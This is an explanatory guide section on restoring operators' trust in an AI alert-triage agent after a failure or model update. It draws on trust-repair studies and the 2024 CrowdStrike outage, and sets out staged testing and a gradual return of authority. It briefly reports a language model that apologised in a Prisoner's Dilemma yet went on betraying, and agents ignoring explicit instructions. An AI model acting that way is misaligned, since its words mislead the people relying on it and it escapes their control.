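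## Restoring trust after a failure or an update

The record that operators get at handover stays accurate until the supplier changes the system or it makes a new kind of mistake. After a failure, a SOC has to both fix the system and restore operators' trust in it. Analysts may go on distrusting an agent long after its fault is fixed, or trust it again while the fault remains.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

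Operators respond when a detector raises an alert and do other work when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should make them slower to respond to alerts, and misses should make them less willing to rely on its silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, a second had an alarm that was always right, a third had one that gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth had one that missed 32 of the 40 failures.

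As expected, students whose alarm often missed failures still responded to its true alarms about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.37 and 0.41 seconds), but they watched the gauge more when the alarm was silent. Their joystick work suffered, with an average tracking error of 182, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm.

False alarms did both kinds of damage. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with the 0.91 seconds that students with no alarm took to spot a failure, probably because they checked the gauge first. Their tracking error while the alarm was silent was 243. Yet this alarm never missed a failure, and the researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying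 that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

The groups had only eight students each, and the faulty alarms were wrong in 40% of trials. The screen also showed students after each trial whether their answer was right. SOC analysts rarely learn of a miss, so false alarms probably reduce their trust steadily, while misses hardly affect it until one leads to a serious incident.

### What apologies and explanations can do

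Explaining why a system might err can restore trust in it without making it more accurate. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing this made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

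An explanation is more useful if it helps people predict the next mistake. The university's early agent once flagged an ordinary picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name as an SQL injection. Analysts who know this can check file names on similar alerts, but the mistake will recur until somebody changes the agent.

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) lists 15 ways for a machine to repair trust, none of which makes it perform better. They include apologies, promises to improve, explanations, denials and claiming that no error occurred. The paper also describes "trust dampening", which lowers trust that is too high, for example by warning people about the system's limits. One use is after a mistake that people haven't noticed, which is the case for most misses in a SOC. When one analyst discovers that the agent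 closed an alert about a real attack, the others still trust it on that type of alert and need a warning.

Most experiments on trust repair use robots, and the benefits are small. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood called the overall effect of trust repair "so small that it's not practically meaningful". *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology.

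How well an explanation restores trust also depends on why the failure happened. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people met a hazard that their human or robot partner had either failed to detect or accepted in order to take the fastest route. Explaining the error restored people's belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining the choice restored only their belief in its ability. Similarly, an agent that wrongly closes an alert may have misread a log, or it may have followed a threshold that the SOC's managers set knowing it would let some attacks through. If the threshold was the cause, telling analysts that the agent misread something would hide a decision they might want to challenge.

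People can regain trust in a system without an apology if they see it succeed. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and asked them to bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes after a failure restored their willingness to bet on the robot. Anyone can see whether a robot has dropped something, but an analyst often can't tell whether a closed alert was harmless. A SOC therefore has to produce visible successes by testing the system on alerts with known answers.

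Language models' fluent apologies are a poor guide to what they will do next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested pairs of identical models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. They told the models how the previous round had ended, let them apologise, and then asked for their next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had betrayed it, but went on to choose betrayal even when the other player cooperated. In another version, models could offer compensation, and apologies with compensation after a betrayal led to mutual cooperation for only two of the four models. No people took part, and the game has little in common with triage. A simpler reason to discount an apology in a SOC is that it normally changes neither the model nor its instructions, so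 the next ticket goes to the same system.

Experiencing failures doesn't necessarily put people off agents. Mittal, Neville and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about different kinds of failure in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). Users who had experienced a given failure rated it as less severe, and were more willing to keep delegating, than users who had only read about it. This may be partly because people put off by failures no longer used agents frequently and so weren't in the study. Participants also expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice, so their relaxed attitude may come mostly from failures that were easy to catch.

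### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Bitkom, a German association of digital companies. Falcon runs a sensor on each computer, and part of that sensor works inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a type of detection rule that could check 21 pieces of information about a computer's activity. The sensor supplied only 20. This did no harm while every rule accepted any value for the 21st, because the sensor never looked for it. But one of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value. When the sensor looked for it, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

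The fault had passed several checks:

| Check | Why it didn't reveal the fault |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | All accepted any value for the 21st item |
| Stress test | Its test rule also accepted any value |
| Software that validates new rules | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 items |
| Several earlier releases to customers | None of their rules used the 21st item |

This was a fault in automated defence software, not a machine-learning error. The update contained pattern-matching rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from the AI models on its sensor. The case is still relevant to AI systems because months of trouble-free use had never tested the part that failed.

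CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It also began releasing new rules in stages, starting with a small test group and stopping if problems appeared. Customers can now choose where and when to install these rules, and can subscribe to notes that describe each update. A company with 10,000 computers could try an update on 100 of them for a few hours first. A similar fault would then crash only those 100, but the other 9,900 would wait longer for protection against a new attack.

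By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were back online. The effect on customers' trust is harder to establish. Bitkom and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, surveyed 331 affected companies, and Bitkom's *CrowdStrike* (2024) reports that almost half had to stop operations temporarily. According to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike outage is causing businesses to switch security vendors*, one in ten were changing their security supplier, and about one in five planned to revise how they choose one. Help Net Security's *Organizations are changing cybersecurity providers in wake of Crowdstrike outage* (2024) notes that the BSI said the survey was not representative. Only 62% of the companies had been hit directly. The others were affected through suppliers, partners or customers and may never have used CrowdStrike, so the survey can't show what share of CrowdStrike's customers left.

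The company's accounts suggest that few customers left. CrowdStrike (2025) reported a gross retention rate of 97% for the year to January 2025, meaning that it lost about 3% of its recurring revenue from existing customers. Net retention, which also counts what those customers added, fell from 119% to 112% over the same year, according to Latka, a site that analyses software companies' finances. Customers were therefore increasing their spending by less than before. In the summer of 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) reported record second-quarter growth in recurring revenue.

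Revenue is a weak measure of reliance because replacing security software on thousands of computers is expensive and contracts can last for years. These figures also don't show whether operators now delay updates or check the product's verdicts more carefully. OTRS Group's *CrowdStrike Incident Has Shaken Companies Awake* reports that 93% of surveyed companies said they had increased their precautions, but OTRS sells security management software, and the precautions could range from a new backup plan to a second supplier.

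### What to do after a wrong decision

Suppose an agent has authority to close alerts. On 12 January it closes an "impossible traveler" alert because one of the two logins came through the company's own VPN. Nine days later, an analyst finds that an intruder had stolen an employee's VPN password. (The case is invented.)

The SOC should start by narrowing the agent's authority the same day. The agent can still recommend closing alerts in the affected class, but an analyst has to approve each closure. The class should include every alert the faulty reasoning could affect, which here means any alert the agent would close because an address belongs to the VPN. Restricting only "impossible traveler" alerts would let the agent repeat the mistake on other types. Switching the agent off would return hundreds of sound decisions a day to analysts who may not have time for them.

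Next, before any repair, analysts search the agent's log for similar past decisions, because another intruder may still have access. Suppose the agent closed 240 alerts for the same reason in the previous 90 days. Analysts investigate all of them again, without seeing the agent's report, and find seven more attacks.

Somebody then has to correct the agent and test it again. The obvious correction is a new instruction, such as "Do not treat a VPN address as proof that the user is genuine." Mittal and colleagues found that changing the instructions was also the most common remedy among the users they studied, making up 36% of the long-term changes those users described for failures they had experienced. But in the Reddit posts they analysed, 13% of the reported failures involved agents ignoring an explicit instruction, so a new instruction can't be assumed to work until it has been tested.

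The corrected agent should catch the eight attacks and still close most of the 232 harmless alerts. Without the second requirement, an agent that escalated everything would pass. Whoever writes the correction should work from only some of the cases and keep the rest for the test, because a correction can fit the cases it was based on and fail on others. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each case needs several runs. The test should also include other types of alert, because a new instruction can change verdicts that used to be right.

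Eight old attacks are too few, especially if the same intruder was behind several of them, so the SOC also stages new ones. It can then tell its operators what changed:

> On 12 January the agent closed a real attack because one login came through our VPN. We found seven more among 240 similar alerts. The agent now also checks whether the user has logged in from that device before. It caught 38 of 40 staged attacks. The two it missed came from the employee's own laptop, so those logins still need a human check. Until further notice, the agent can't close these alerts without approval.

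This notice explains the cause and also includes the test result and the remaining weakness. It gives an analyst reason to trust the agent more on unfamiliar devices, but not on the employee's own laptop.

### When to return authority

Before the test starts, the SOC should write down the conditions for returning authority to the agent. Otherwise the team may decide that the agent has done well enough as soon as the queue gets long.

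One possible condition is a run of correct decisions. If an agent is wrong with probability p each time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets n decisions right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that a perfect run still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 decisions, p is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%.

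| Correct decisions in a row | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Whether 5% is good enough depends on how often the agent makes the decision and how much harm a mistake does. The invented SOC had eight of these attacks in 90 days, or about 32 a year, so a 5% miss rate would mean one or two missed attacks a year. To bring that down to about one every three years, the SOC would need to see 300 correct decisions in a row.

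The 60 decisions must also test the fault the agent had. If it missed attacks, all 60 should involve attacks, most of them staged, because nearly all ordinary alerts are harmless. The attacks should vary, because 60 copies of the same one would show little about how the agent handles others, just as CrowdStrike's earlier releases showed nothing about the 21st item. A separate set of harmless alerts is needed to check that the agent hasn't started to escalate everything.

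The SOC also has to set the test's starting point beforehand. If it waits for 60 correct decisions in a row and restarts the count after each mistake, even a bad agent will eventually pass. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would need about 414 decisions on average, which could take less than two weeks in a busy queue. A fairer rule sets the number of test cases and the permitted number of mistakes in advance. For example, one mistake in 93 cases gives the same assurance as none in 60.

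An agent that passes its tests can regain its authority one level at a time. At first, it might close an alert only if no analyst objects within an hour. A month later, it might close alerts immediately and report them afterwards. During that month, the SOC can check the agent through blind review of a random sample of its alerts, and check the operators by planting a few errors among the agent's verdicts. If the operators reject most of the agent's correct verdicts, the repair has worked but their trust hasn't recovered. If they accept the planted errors, they trust the agent too much, however good its test results were.

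### New versions with no visible failure

A new model version needs the same treatment even if the old one never failed, because the evidence that justified the agent's authority came from the old version. Higher overall accuracy can hide new mistakes. Suppose the old version is right on 930 of 1,000 past alerts and the new one on 950. The new version may have corrected 50 mistakes and introduced 30. If most of those 30 are missed takeovers of cloud accounts, the update has made the SOC less safe even though the agent is more accurate.

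Operators are also badly placed to notice new errors after an update, because they have learned to check where the old version went wrong. They will keep checking tunnel alerts, for example, while accepting the new version's verdicts on cloud accounts, where the old version was reliable. The more reliable the old version was on a type of alert, the less closely operators will check the new version's verdicts on it.

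Comparing two versions takes less work than testing one from the beginning. If a SOC runs both on the same 1,000 alerts and their verdicts differ on 80, its analysts need to examine only those 80. With only two possible verdicts, exactly one version is right on each, so the analysts can count the mistakes the new version corrects and the ones it introduces. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the SOC still needs staged attacks and alerts with known answers.

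The same applies to changes in an agent's instructions, tools or data sources, which may not come with a new version number. In interviews for *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026), practitioners said that poor monitoring and documentation of AI models over time damages trust. Without clear documentation, they could not defend the use of AI in an audit, which made analysts reluctant to use it. One participant added that a tool soon becomes irrelevant once analysts stop engaging with its results, even if it stays installed. A SOC should therefore ask its supplier for advance notice and a description of each change, and the option to keep the old version until testing is finished.

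Some updates, such as a fix for a prompt injection weakness, can't wait. The SOC can install them immediately but limit the agent to recommendations until the comparison is complete. Analysts will have more alerts to approve for a few days, but they won't be relying on untested decisions.
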